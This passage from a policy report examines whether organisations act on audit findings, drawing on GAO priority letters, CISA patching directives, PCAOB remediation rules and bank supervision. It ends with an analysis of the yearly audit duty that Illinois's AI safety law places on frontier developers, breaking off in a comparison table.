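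GAO (2014) said one reason for agencies to trust its recommendations is the quality of its reports, in which each finding rests on a documented cause and effect. GAO was explaining its own success as an auditor and did not compare its reports with weaker ones.

VA's record also fits, since the department dealt with MITRE's findings about particular systems much more readily than with those about its overall programme. However, specific recommendations often concern easier jobs, and there is much less evidence that rewording a vague recommendation would get the same weakness fixed sooner.

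### Agreement during the audit

The evidence on whether consensus matters is mixed. Keulen calls consensus between auditors, staff, senior managers and political leaders the best predictor of an audit's effect. Put's list of factors also includes a constructive relationship during the audit, with trust and open dialogue.

Johnsen and colleagues found no clear evidence that good communication led to more change, although they had expected it to. Officials who felt that the auditors had listened to their comments were much more likely to call the audit useful (a correlation of 0.54), but hardly more likely to report changes (0.13, which could be chance). Stressful audits were associated with slightly more change, but the researchers measured stress partly by asking whether the audit had led to more controls and more work, which are themselves kinds of change.

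VA's record also provides no evidence that agencies are more likely to act on recommendations they agree with, since its auditors closed more of the recommendations VA had rejected than of those it had accepted.

Even where officials act more often on recommendations they agree with, the audit may not be the cause, because officials readily agree to what they already planned to do. An earlier Norwegian study found that organisations with existing plans made more changes after an audit, but neither the Estonian study nor the four-country Nordic one confirmed this.

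### An owner, a budget and new leaders

Most of the evidence that recommendations need a named owner and enough money comes from case histories, so it is weak, though the cases are fairly persuasive. Neither requirement is among Put's nine factors, and the Nordic researchers did not test them.

Security weaknesses seem more likely to get fixed when someone specific is responsible for them. At VA, devices without a clear owner went unpatched, and OPM's security improved once professional officers took charge of it. Cochrane's review of medical trials also suggests that individual responsibility matters, since feedback on a doctor's own practice was associated with larger effects than feedback on a team's. Naming an owner takes little effort, so auditors have little to lose by recommending it.

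Replacing an obsolete system requires money. At OPM, some offices let their authorisations lapse because they had not budgeted for the contractors who did the work. But money isn't enough. Huawei promised $2 billion, and two years later British specialists still saw no overall improvement in its engineering. Some Dutch ministries told researchers that audits had raised their operating costs without any medium-term benefit.

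The evidence on leadership change is weaker still. Put counts a change in management as a chance event that can influence what an audit achieves, and notes that an audit can also happen to coincide with a reform. A new leader could speed up repairs or slow them down. OPM's director ordered the agency to centralise security in 2012, which eventually resolved an old finding. At VA, turnover among technology chiefs may have slowed repairs. The surveys don't show which effect is more common.

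### Going back to check

Moderate evidence links systematic follow-up to implementation. In three of the groups that Torres and colleagues identified, the share of bodies that follow up is close to or somewhat above the share that report organisations carrying out their recommendations. The French bodies are the one large exception, since all nine follow up but only two report much implementation.

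Only three of the nine French bodies agreed that a lack of consequences for ignoring recommendations reduced the effect of their audits, compared with eight of the 11 Germanic ones. These figures hardly support the researchers' claim that the French bodies see this lack of consequences as their greatest limitation.

Other differences between the groups could explain some of the pattern. Most UK-Nordic bodies audited organisations that already had performance measures and quantified objectives, which probably made recommendations easier to carry out and progress easier to check. French bodies may also be more pessimistic because they check consistently and know how often no action has followed.

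The survey did not distinguish follow-up that relies on a manager's letter from follow-up that includes a retest, a difference that is critical for security weaknesses.

### Parliament and the press

Put describes a study in which officials acted on findings they agreed with, whether or not parliament debated them, and resisted the others unless parliament pressed them. If this holds generally, legislators should spend their limited time on the recommendations that agencies reject, such as the 19 that VA rejected in its latest security audit.

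The European comparison moderately supports the idea that parliamentary attention helps get recommendations acted on. Parliaments regularly discuss the reports of almost all the Germanic audit bodies, and nine of these 11 bodies said that governments often introduce reforms as a result. Only half of the UK-Nordic bodies said so. But discussion alone achieves little. Parliaments also discuss most reports in the "other" group, where only three of the 12 bodies reported much implementation.

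In the Netherlands, according to Keulen, parliamentary involvement sometimes sped up repairs, but it sometimes added red tape or left ministries unsure what parliament wanted, and they then did nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether press coverage makes organisations more likely to change after an audit. Keulen writes that media attention increased the audit's effect in all the cases studied, usually by helping somebody hold officials to account, but led to changes inside the organisation in only about half. In the Nordic survey, coverage that damaged an organisation's reputation or put a minister under pressure was associated with more accountability, but not clearly with more change. Morin found no link between media attention and change in Canada, and Raudla and colleagues found only partial support for such a link in Estonia.

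These results suggest that publicity often gets somebody blamed without getting the problem fixed. If so, publishing the details of a security weakness may not be worth the risk of helping an intruder.

### GAO's priority letters

Since 2015, GAO has regularly sought top-level attention by writing to the heads of selected agencies about the open recommendations it considers most important, with copies to congressional committees. In April 2019 it began publishing the letters to draw attention to recommendations that agencies had not addressed (GAO, 2019).

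In the most recent round, Homeland Security carried out five of 39 priority recommendations in 14 months, and NASA carried out none. GAO's latest letter to NASA lists four, but GAO added one of those during the year, so NASA had failed to finish three. NASA may still have made progress on those three, because the letter counts only recommendations that it has fully implemented. GAO reports the status of unfinished recommendations in a separate public database.

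The table adds earlier letters to the two agencies and the latest results for two others. The figures come from GAO, except those for Homeland Security's first period, which come from *GAO Says Recommendations Led to DHS IT Management, Disaster Response & Recovery Improvements* (Edwards, 2024).

| Agency | Period | Carried out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | June 2023 to August 2024 | 16 of 42 | 38% |
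| Homeland Security | August 2024 to May 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Homeland Security | May 2025 to July 2026 | 5 of 39 | 13% |
| NASA | May 2023 to June 2024 | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| NASA | June 2024 to August 2025 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| NASA | August 2025 to August 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Justice | May 2025 to June 2026 | 3 of 17 | 18% |
| Director of National Intelligence | May 2025 to July 2026 | 1 of 14 | 7% |

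These shares are much lower than Homeland Security's overall rate of 86%, partly because that rate covers five years. At a steady pace, the department would have finished about 37% of its open recommendations in any 14 months, but it finished 13% of the priority ones in the latest period.

This still doesn't show that the letters fail, because GAO picks hard cases. GAO's *Priority Recommendations* explains that the list consists of important recommendations that agencies have not implemented, so one that an agency carries out within weeks has little chance of getting onto it. Those that remain are often large or disputed. One on NASA's list, from December 2019, is to prepare a full cost estimate for a moon mission. Another is to assess cybersecurity risk across the whole organisation, which would require work from many offices.

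The selection can also get worse over time, because if an agency finishes the easier items on its list each year, the next letter will contain a larger share of difficult ones unless GAO adds enough new recommendations. This may explain part of the decline at Homeland Security and NASA. Homeland Security also had to limit its operations for months in 2025 and 2026 because Congress had not approved its funding. The numbers are small, especially at NASA, so some of the decline could be due to chance.

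The length of a priority list is also a poor measure of how many recommendations an agency has implemented. The Director of National Intelligence's list shrank from 14 recommendations to six, but the office had implemented only one. GAO had removed the priority label from eight others and added one recommendation to the list.

Testing whether the letters work would require comparing priority recommendations with equally difficult ones that GAO left out of the letters. The results so far show only that a letter to the head of an agency, with copies to Congress, often isn't enough to get a hard recommendation carried out within about a year. In its latest letters, GAO reminds Congress that lawmakers can also hold hearings on the agencies' progress or withhold funds.

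### Inspectors general since 2025

The US system for following up on audit recommendations has lost staff and experienced leaders since January 2025. On January 24, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of 18 agencies, according to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025). The Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency* counts 17 dismissals of presidential appointees. CBPP, a think tank, counts 15 Senate-confirmed officials and argues that the removals were illegal because the administration did not give Congress the required 30 days' notice. The inspectors general of Homeland Security and Justice kept their jobs.

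The White House also blocked funds for the council that supports inspectors general across government. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the president had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026.

The workforce of inspector general offices fell 16.6% from January 2025 to early 2026, compared with 12% for the rest of the civil service, according to The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026). During the hiring freeze, acting inspectors general had to ask the heads of the agencies they monitored for permission to hire. By July 2026, the average office in a Cabinet department was 19% smaller than at the end of 2024, according to Newhouse's *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (2026).

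Output fell more slowly at first. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* counts 1,999 audits, inspections and evaluations across government in fiscal 2025, only 2% fewer than the year before. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that in the first half of fiscal 2026, inspectors general in the Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits than their average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. Government shutdowns make this period harder to judge because they affected when inspectors general released their reports to Congress. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), which also reports a decline, needed a correction in August for this reason.

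These figures count staff and reports, so they can't show whether agencies became slower to carry out recommendations. Implementation rates could even rise, because fewer audits would produce fewer new, unfinished recommendations.

At VA, it is hard to tell whether changes at the inspector general's office have affected the security audits. The president replaced the inspector general with Cheryl Mason, who had been a senior adviser to the VA secretary. The yearly security audit continued under her, and the auditors still kept most of the old recommendations open. They tested fewer systems than the year before, but an outside firm did the testing, and no evidence links the smaller sample to her appointment or to staff cuts.

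Losing access to the data needed for checks threatens follow-up more directly. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* cites a March 2026 letter in which Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress that his office had been refused or had lost access to several of the department's databases, many of them on immigration and border security. His office also failed to publish its last two half-yearly reports, possibly in part because of the funding lapses.

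Piper calculates in *Weakening the watchdogs* that the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut funding for Cabinet inspectors general by 12% on average. The request would remove 85 jobs from the Homeland Security inspector general's office and end outside contracts that include cybersecurity testing, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The White House says a "limited federal workforce" would take over the contractors' work. If these employees can't do as many technical tests, the office may have to rely more on the department's own documents to decide whether a weakness has been fixed.

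## What do sanctions and binding orders add?

Ordering federal agencies to fix security holes seems to get more holes fixed on time than advice does, though agencies still miss many deadlines. Most of the evidence comes from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. CISA warns private companies about weaknesses, but they are free to ignore the warnings. It also administers directives that federal civilian agencies must obey.

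### About half the warnings were followed by a fix

CISA (2023) announced a pilot programme to search critical infrastructure organisations' systems for weaknesses that ransomware gangs often use, and to warn the owners. According to CIO Dive, a technology news site, CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023. In 852 cases (49%), the owner patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline.

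The pilot had no control group, so we can't tell how many owners would have acted anyway. In the randomised email trials, notices produced between about 2 and 13 extra fixes per 100. At those rates, CISA's warnings would have caused roughly 40 to 220 of the 852 fixes. The true number could be higher, because owners may take a warning from the government more seriously than an email from a stranger.

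### Thirty days to patch

Before 2015, federal agencies had no common time limit for patching critical vulnerabilities, and they sometimes took 200 to 300 days, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). Directive 15-01 then set the 30-day limit for internet-facing systems. Homeland Security scanned these systems itself, so it didn't have to rely on the agencies' reports of what they had fixed. The table shows the results from GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020).

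| Year, starting 21 May | Fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical vulnerabilities on time, or 69%. The median fix time under the order is far shorter than the earlier 200 to 300 days, but those figures describe slow cases rather than typical ones. Nobody has published a median for the years before the order that would allow a fair comparison.

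Other things changed besides the order. OPM disclosed its breach in 2015, which gave every agency another reason to hurry. Homeland Security also sent agencies weekly reports of its scan results, and some of the improvement may have come from those reports rather than from the legal duty.

In the fourth year the on-time rate fell by 24 percentage points, although the order was as binding as before. Officials blamed the 35-day government shutdown, when agencies had to send home many of the people who did the patching.

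In April 2019 the department replaced 15-01 with directive 19-02, which cut the limit for fixing critical vulnerabilities to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for the next most serious category. GAO's figures end a month later, too early to show how agencies coped. An agency that couldn't meet the new limits had to submit a plan with its constraints, temporary protections and an expected finish date, much like the plans agencies write after ordinary audit findings.

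### A list of flaws that attackers already use

Under Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, CISA instead keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and agencies must fix each one by a set date. The duty also covers systems that contractors run for an agency, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*. The directive is binding in the sense that agencies have a legal duty to follow it. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

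CISA's own figures allow a rough comparison between organisations with and without this duty. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. The fall was 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's free scanning service. The second group also learned about its weaknesses from CISA, but had no duty to fix them.

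CISA did not give the starting points, which makes the comparison less useful. If agencies began with 50% of listed flaws exposed for that long and the volunteers with 20%, falls of 72% and 31% would leave both groups at about 14%. The volunteers had also chosen to have CISA scan them, so they probably cared more about security than most.

Scanning may speed up repairs considerably even without a binding order. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the average repair time among infrastructure organisations enrolled in the scanning service fell from 60 days to 30 in the two years to August 2024. Enrolment nearly doubled over the same period, to 7,791, so some of the improvement may reflect newcomers who already made repairs quickly.

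### Agencies compared with everyone else

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compares federal agencies with all other organisations, using outside measurements from Bitsight, a security ratings company that scans the whole internet. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points.

For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for everyone else. This gap was larger than average, but agencies still missed the deadline for almost half of these flaws.

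It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the order. Federal agencies tend to be large, and in Bitsight's data, organisations with more employees fix listed flaws faster. The comparison group includes organisations worldwide, many of which may never have heard of CISA's deadlines. A fairer test would compare agencies with large American organisations that use the same scanning service, before and after the order.

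The scans also covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, because Bitsight can detect flaws only in internet-facing systems. Agencies may do worse on their internal networks, where outsiders can't check, or better if internal systems are easier to take offline for repairs.

Flaws on the list get fixed sooner than others almost everywhere. Across all organisations, the median time to fix was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the rest. But nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and owners fix critical flaws faster whether or not they are listed. Being on the list made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. The list may therefore work mostly by directing people to the worst problems, which a non-binding list could also do.

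The deadlines are also less clear than they should be. Goldstein and his co-authors give 15 days for internet-facing flaws and 25 days for others, whereas Edwards groups the catalogue's deadlines into one week, two weeks, three weeks and six months. An agency has to look up the deadline for each flaw to judge whether it is late, because it can't rely on one official's summary.

### Orders that agencies met late, or couldn't prove they met

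Agencies routinely missed the hard deadlines in binding directives, according to FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019), and CISA was often still helping late agencies long afterwards. A 2016 directive gave agencies 45 days to protect firewalls and similar devices from known hacking tools. After six months they had dealt with about half of the affected devices. They reported finishing in October 2018, roughly two years late. The delay was partly due to the amount of old equipment they had to replace.

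Homeland Security had to rely on agencies' reports because its scans couldn't reach the devices, which were inside the agencies' networks. When GAO examined 12 agencies, five said they had met the 45-day deadline, five had sent plans and finished later, and two could not show that they had finished. The department nevertheless recorded that every agency had complied.

For three of the five directives GAO reviewed, the department relied entirely on agencies' own reports. Jeanette Manfra, one of its senior cybersecurity officials, told FCW that assessors who checked such reports found much that made the reports hard to rely on. If no one tests compliance, a binding order has the same weakness as a recommendation that an auditor closes based on a manager's letter.

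Agencies found it much easier to obey an order to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Within about seven months, all of them said they had removed the software or had never had it. But 10 of the 12 agencies GAO examined reported they had none to begin with, which may explain the success better than the order's legal force does.

The department also missed its own targets under a directive on the government's most valuable systems. It was supposed to assess 142 of these systems a year, but it assessed 61 in fiscal 2018 and 73 in fiscal 2019.

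### Twelve months to avoid publication

A regulator can also pressure an organisation by threatening to publish its findings. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its reports have a public part, on faults in particular audits, and a private part, on weaknesses in the firm's quality control. The faults resemble the system findings of a security audit, and the weaknesses resemble its programme findings.

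Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) sets out the procedure. The firm submits evidence of what it has done, and inspectors judge whether the remedy is a real change, addresses the criticism, is well designed, is in operation, and is working or likely to work. If the board decides the remedy is inadequate, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review the decision. Unless the SEC overturns it, the board publishes the criticism.

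The board can accept good faith and reasonable progress rather than a complete fix, which is sensible when a firm has to retrain thousands of people. But it is stricter about repeat criticisms. A firm that offers the same kind of remedy as last time may fail, and training alone may not be enough.

In 2024 the board made decisions on 101 inspection reports, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). In about 66% of them it was satisfied on every criticism, and in the other 34% it found at least one that the firm had not dealt with. These figures don't give the share of individual criticisms remedied, because a firm that fixed four out of five counts the same as one that fixed none.

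This rate isn't comparable with GAO's 77%, which measures individual recommendations over five years. We also can't tell from it what the threat of publication adds, since every firm faces that threat. Firms also get help. They submitted two drafts on average, and the board's staff commented on them. Some firms might have made the same changes after private advice with no deadline.

Publication does seem to hurt firms. In a 2014 study of smaller accounting firms, Albert Nagy found that they lost market share after the board published criticism they had failed to address. That gives other firms a reason to meet the deadline, though it doesn't show that their audits got better. Clients may also read too much into published criticism. When the board published criticisms of Deloitte in 2011, PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explained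 that the decision reflected only the firm's efforts over those 12 months, not anything it had done since.

### The rule survives, but the regulator has changed

The 12-month rule is still in force. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

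The inspection results improved sharply at about the same time. Among the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the board or the SEC softened some findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process. The firms may also have improved, as they had the year before.

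These are findings about particular audits, which the board publishes without waiting 12 months. But the same doubt applies to any remediation rate that depends on a regulator's satisfaction, because the rate rises if the regulator becomes easier to satisfy. The new board also plans to inspect firms' whole quality-control systems instead of looking for faults in individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That might address the causes of repeat findings, but more of the criticism could then be private at first.

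### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank supervisors have stronger powers than most auditors and can escalate in steps. At the Federal Reserve, an examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix within a reasonable time, or a "matter requiring immediate attention" for more urgent problems. Both are confidential. If the bank doesn't act, supervisors can move to a memorandum of understanding, an informal and usually private agreement, and then to a public order or a fine.

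Silicon Valley Bank had 31 of these findings open when it failed in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. That was about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which Michael Barr led and published that April. Some findings concerned the bank's liquidity, or its ability to meet withdrawals. Supervisors had been preparing a memorandum of understanding since 2022, but the bank failed before they issued it.

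Barr concluded that supervisors had seen some of the problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. He partly blamed a change in policy and culture over the preceding years, which had led staff to gather more evidence before escalating problems. Barr was in charge of supervision when the bank failed, so he was judging his own institution, but he was still critical of it.

The 31 findings covered many subjects, including technology, and the bank had also lost heavily on bonds as interest rates rose, so it is unclear whether clearing the list would have saved it. The case does show that a power to punish adds little if staff are slow to use it. In practice, the bank could treat its findings much as VA treats its auditors' recommendations.

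American regulators have since moved towards issuing fewer findings. In October 2025 two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed issuing matters requiring attention only for violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The following month the Federal Reserve released instructions for its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than procedures and paperwork.

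Shorter lists could make it easier to escalate the remaining findings, since a bank with three open findings has fewer excuses for not fixing them than one with 31. But shortening the lists might remove weaknesses in how a bank organises its security, which often look like paperwork problems until someone exploits them.

### Brazil's audit lottery

The best experimental evidence on audits backed by the law concerns corruption. Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The auditors published their reports and passed them to prosecutors, among others.

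*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. The lottery sometimes picked the same place again, so chance decided which municipalities fell into each group. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, so auditors found about 46 corrupt acts where they would otherwise have found 50. It also made later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, 20% more likely.

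An audit could reduce corruption by getting bad mayors voted out, or by making the remaining ones fear voters or the courts. Avis and his colleagues built a mathematical model of mayors' and voters' behavior and fitted it to the data. Using it, they estimated that most of the reduction came from mayors expecting harsher consequences outside elections, chiefly legal ones.

The lottery supports the 8% figure directly, but the explanation that fear of punishment caused it depends on the model. To test that explanation, Brazil would have had to audit some municipalities with a promise not to prosecute, which no government is likely to do. The results may also not apply to security. Fear of punishment probably works best when officials can fix a problem just by deciding to, as a mayor can stop stealing, but many security repairs also need money.

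### What force costs

Organisations under orders may do only what the order literally requires. The PCAOB's staff give the example of a firm that is criticised for how it checks accounting estimates and then fixes the problem for only one type of account, such as inventory. Directive 22-01 gave agencies 60 days to assign roles and responsibilities for the repair work in their written policies. An agency could do that by naming an office without changing who patches the servers. More than four years after the directive, VA's auditors were still reporting that nobody there was clearly accountable for security.

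Orders also pull staff away from weaknesses that aren't on the list. *Key Cyber Initiatives from CISA* credits federal agencies with fixing over 12 million instances of listed flaws in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't report what happened to unlisted ones, so the harm from neglecting them is unknown. It could be small, because attackers exploit only a minority of vulnerabilities. But a flaw is listed only after someone has exploited it, so an agency that waits for the listing will sometimes be attacked before it fixes the flaw.

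In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced both 19-02 and 22-01 with directive 26-04, which openly accepts this trade-off by letting agencies defer fixing lower-risk flaws. An agency must consider whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. If all four factors point to high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. In some cases the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, which a count of patched machines would not show.

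Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its providers to adopt matching rules. There are no results yet. Agencies that met barely half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws may struggle with three-day ones.

Penalties also give people a reason to contest findings or hide problems. In July 2026, one large law firm told its clients that there had never been a better time to challenge the PCAOB's findings. An audit firm that expects to lose clients over a published criticism may reasonably spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on fixing the problem.

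Staff at KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, went further by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. They went back over the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly because of this conduct. If nobody had reported it, the firm's inspection results would have improved while its other audits stayed the same.

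## What must an AI developer do after an audit finding?

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit and publish the results, but it won't require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. A developer that breaks its own published safety promises commits a violation, so it could still pay a penalty for the problem that led to a recommendation. Other governments and some of the companies have arranged quite different checks on AI developers.

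### Which developers need an audit, and what it tests

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* incorrectly lists the audits among the measures starting in 2027.

The duty applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that first qualifies after 2027 has 90 days before its duty starts. For example, a company that passed the revenue threshold in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its duty would begin on 1 April.

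The audit tests compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which is mainly about the developer's safety framework, a published document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly than the Act does, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

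A framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who steals them may be able to run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The Act sets no minimum level of protection. The developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but it largely decides what its framework promises, and the auditor will hold it to those promises. An auditor can test a promise to remove former employees' access to weights within 24 hours by comparing a list of leavers with the access logs. A promise to "manage access appropriately" gives the auditor much less to test. Since a broken promise can lead to a penalty, a cautious company lawyer might well prefer the vaguer wording.

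Outsiders may learn little about the security of weights from the Act's incident reports. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might have no duty under the Act to report a theft of weights that harmed nobody. The yearly audit could therefore be the main way the public finds out that a company protects its weights badly.

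### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to scan systems or try to break into them, so an auditor who wants to retest a repair may have to negotiate for permission.

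The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements to the developer's policies and processes. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the power to carry it out. The check on senior staff is promising, since security weaknesses at VA and OPM often persisted because nobody was clearly responsible for fixing them. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also describe the audit's methods, name the people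 who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear at any time in 2028 or later.

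Security findings are especially likely to be redacted, because the developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its cybersecurity. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. However, the Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some.

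The Act doesn't require the developer to show the audit report to its board, though it does require quarterly reports to officers and directors on the concerns employees raise through the company's anonymous reporting process.

### Ignoring advice is lawful, but breaking the framework is not

The Illinois Act's audit provisions don't require a developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations, respond to them or explain why it rejects them. The next auditor doesn't have to report what the developer did about them either. A federal agency must at least respond to GAO's recommendations in writing, so a developer has even fewer obligations after an audit than an agency does.

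Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the US government's own standards include checking on earlier findings. But the Act doesn't specify which standards apply, so a follow-up audit is likely but not certain. The next auditor can at least read last year's full report, because it is among the published documents that the developer must provide unredacted.

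A developer that chooses to answer a finding may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could face a penalty for announcing a repair it knew it had not made, but would not face one for saying nothing about the finding.

The developer's stronger duty is to comply with its framework. Suppose the framework commits it to removing departing staff's access to model weights within 24 hours, and the auditor finds that it often misses this limit. The auditor recommends putting one manager in charge of removals. The developer can lawfully reject that advice and automate removals instead, but it must still meet the 24-hour limit. Appointing the manager would not undo past violations.

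The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so an auditor's finding is evidence of a violation, not a ruling that one occurred. Some deviations may not be penalised. For example, developers must review their frameworks every year, but the Act's list of penalised conduct doesn't mention a missed review.

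The Act gives the Attorney General no express power to order a repair. A developer could pay the penalty and leave the weakness in place, though it would risk a larger penalty for continuing to break its own framework.

### A security finding from 2028 to 2029

The table uses a hypothetical developer as an example. In 2028, the auditor recommends that the developer close the accounts of former staff who still have access to model weights, and that it put one manager in charge of closing such accounts in future.

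| Date | What happens | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The framework promises removal within 24 hours | The developer must publish the framework and comply with it |
| 3 April 2028 | An auditor starts work | The developer must hire the auditor and provide the necessary materials |
| 1 September 2028 | The auditor reports that 9 of 40 leavers kept their access for over a month | The auditor must describe and explain the deviation and include any recommendations |
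| 1 October 2028 | The 30 days for publication end | The developer must have published a summary and the redacted report, and sent the report to the state |
| 15 November 2028 | The developer closes the nine accounts but puts nobody in charge | The framework already required the developer to close the accounts, but nobody has to act on the other recommendation |
| 1 January 2029 | The state agency's first yearly report is due | The agency must summarise safety incidents but need not mention the audit |
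| 2 April 2029 | A different auditor starts work | The developer must provide the full 2028 report along with other materials |
| 3 September 2029 | The new auditor reports that 6 of 50 more recent leavers kept their access | The auditor must describe the new deviation but need not call it a repeat finding |
| 3 October 2029 | The 30 days for publication end | The developer must again have published the results and sent them to the state |

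As with the invented agency's servers, the developer has fixed the system finding but not the programme finding, so the weakness has returned. The share of leavers who kept their access fell from 22.5% to 12%, but with samples this small, the drop could easily be chance. Nobody has to calculate or publish the developer's implementation rate.

The Attorney General could sue over the 2028 violations, but doesn't have to. The maximum penalty would depend on how a court counted them. If the nine accounts were a single violation, it would be $1 million. If each account were a separate violation, and the last eight counted as subsequent violations, it would be $25 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, those amounts are 0.2% and 5% of a year's revenue. The Act also doesn't make clear whether the 2029 lapse would count as a first violation if the state hadn't acted on the 2028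 lapse.

The developer could also make the finding go away by weakening its promise. In December 2028, it might extend the limit for removing a leaver's access from 24 hours to 30 days. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Under the new limit, a leaver who kept access for three weeks would no longer put the developer in breach, but the weights would be no safer. Some such changes will be reasonable, because a company may discover that its original promise was unworkable. Readers should still compare each year's framework with the last before treating a shorter list of deviations as an improvement.

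Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A company could then find and fix weaknesses before its first public report. But the Act wouldn't require it to publish the trial's findings, so outsiders might never learn what the auditor found or whether the company fixed it.

### What follows a finding elsewhere

Illinois's arrangement is stricter than most in America, but weaker than the European Union's.

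| Arrangement | Who examines the developer | What follows a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Publication, and a possible penalty if the developer broke its framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor, if the developer chooses to have an audit | A report to the developer with proposed remedies, and possible effects in a lawsuit |
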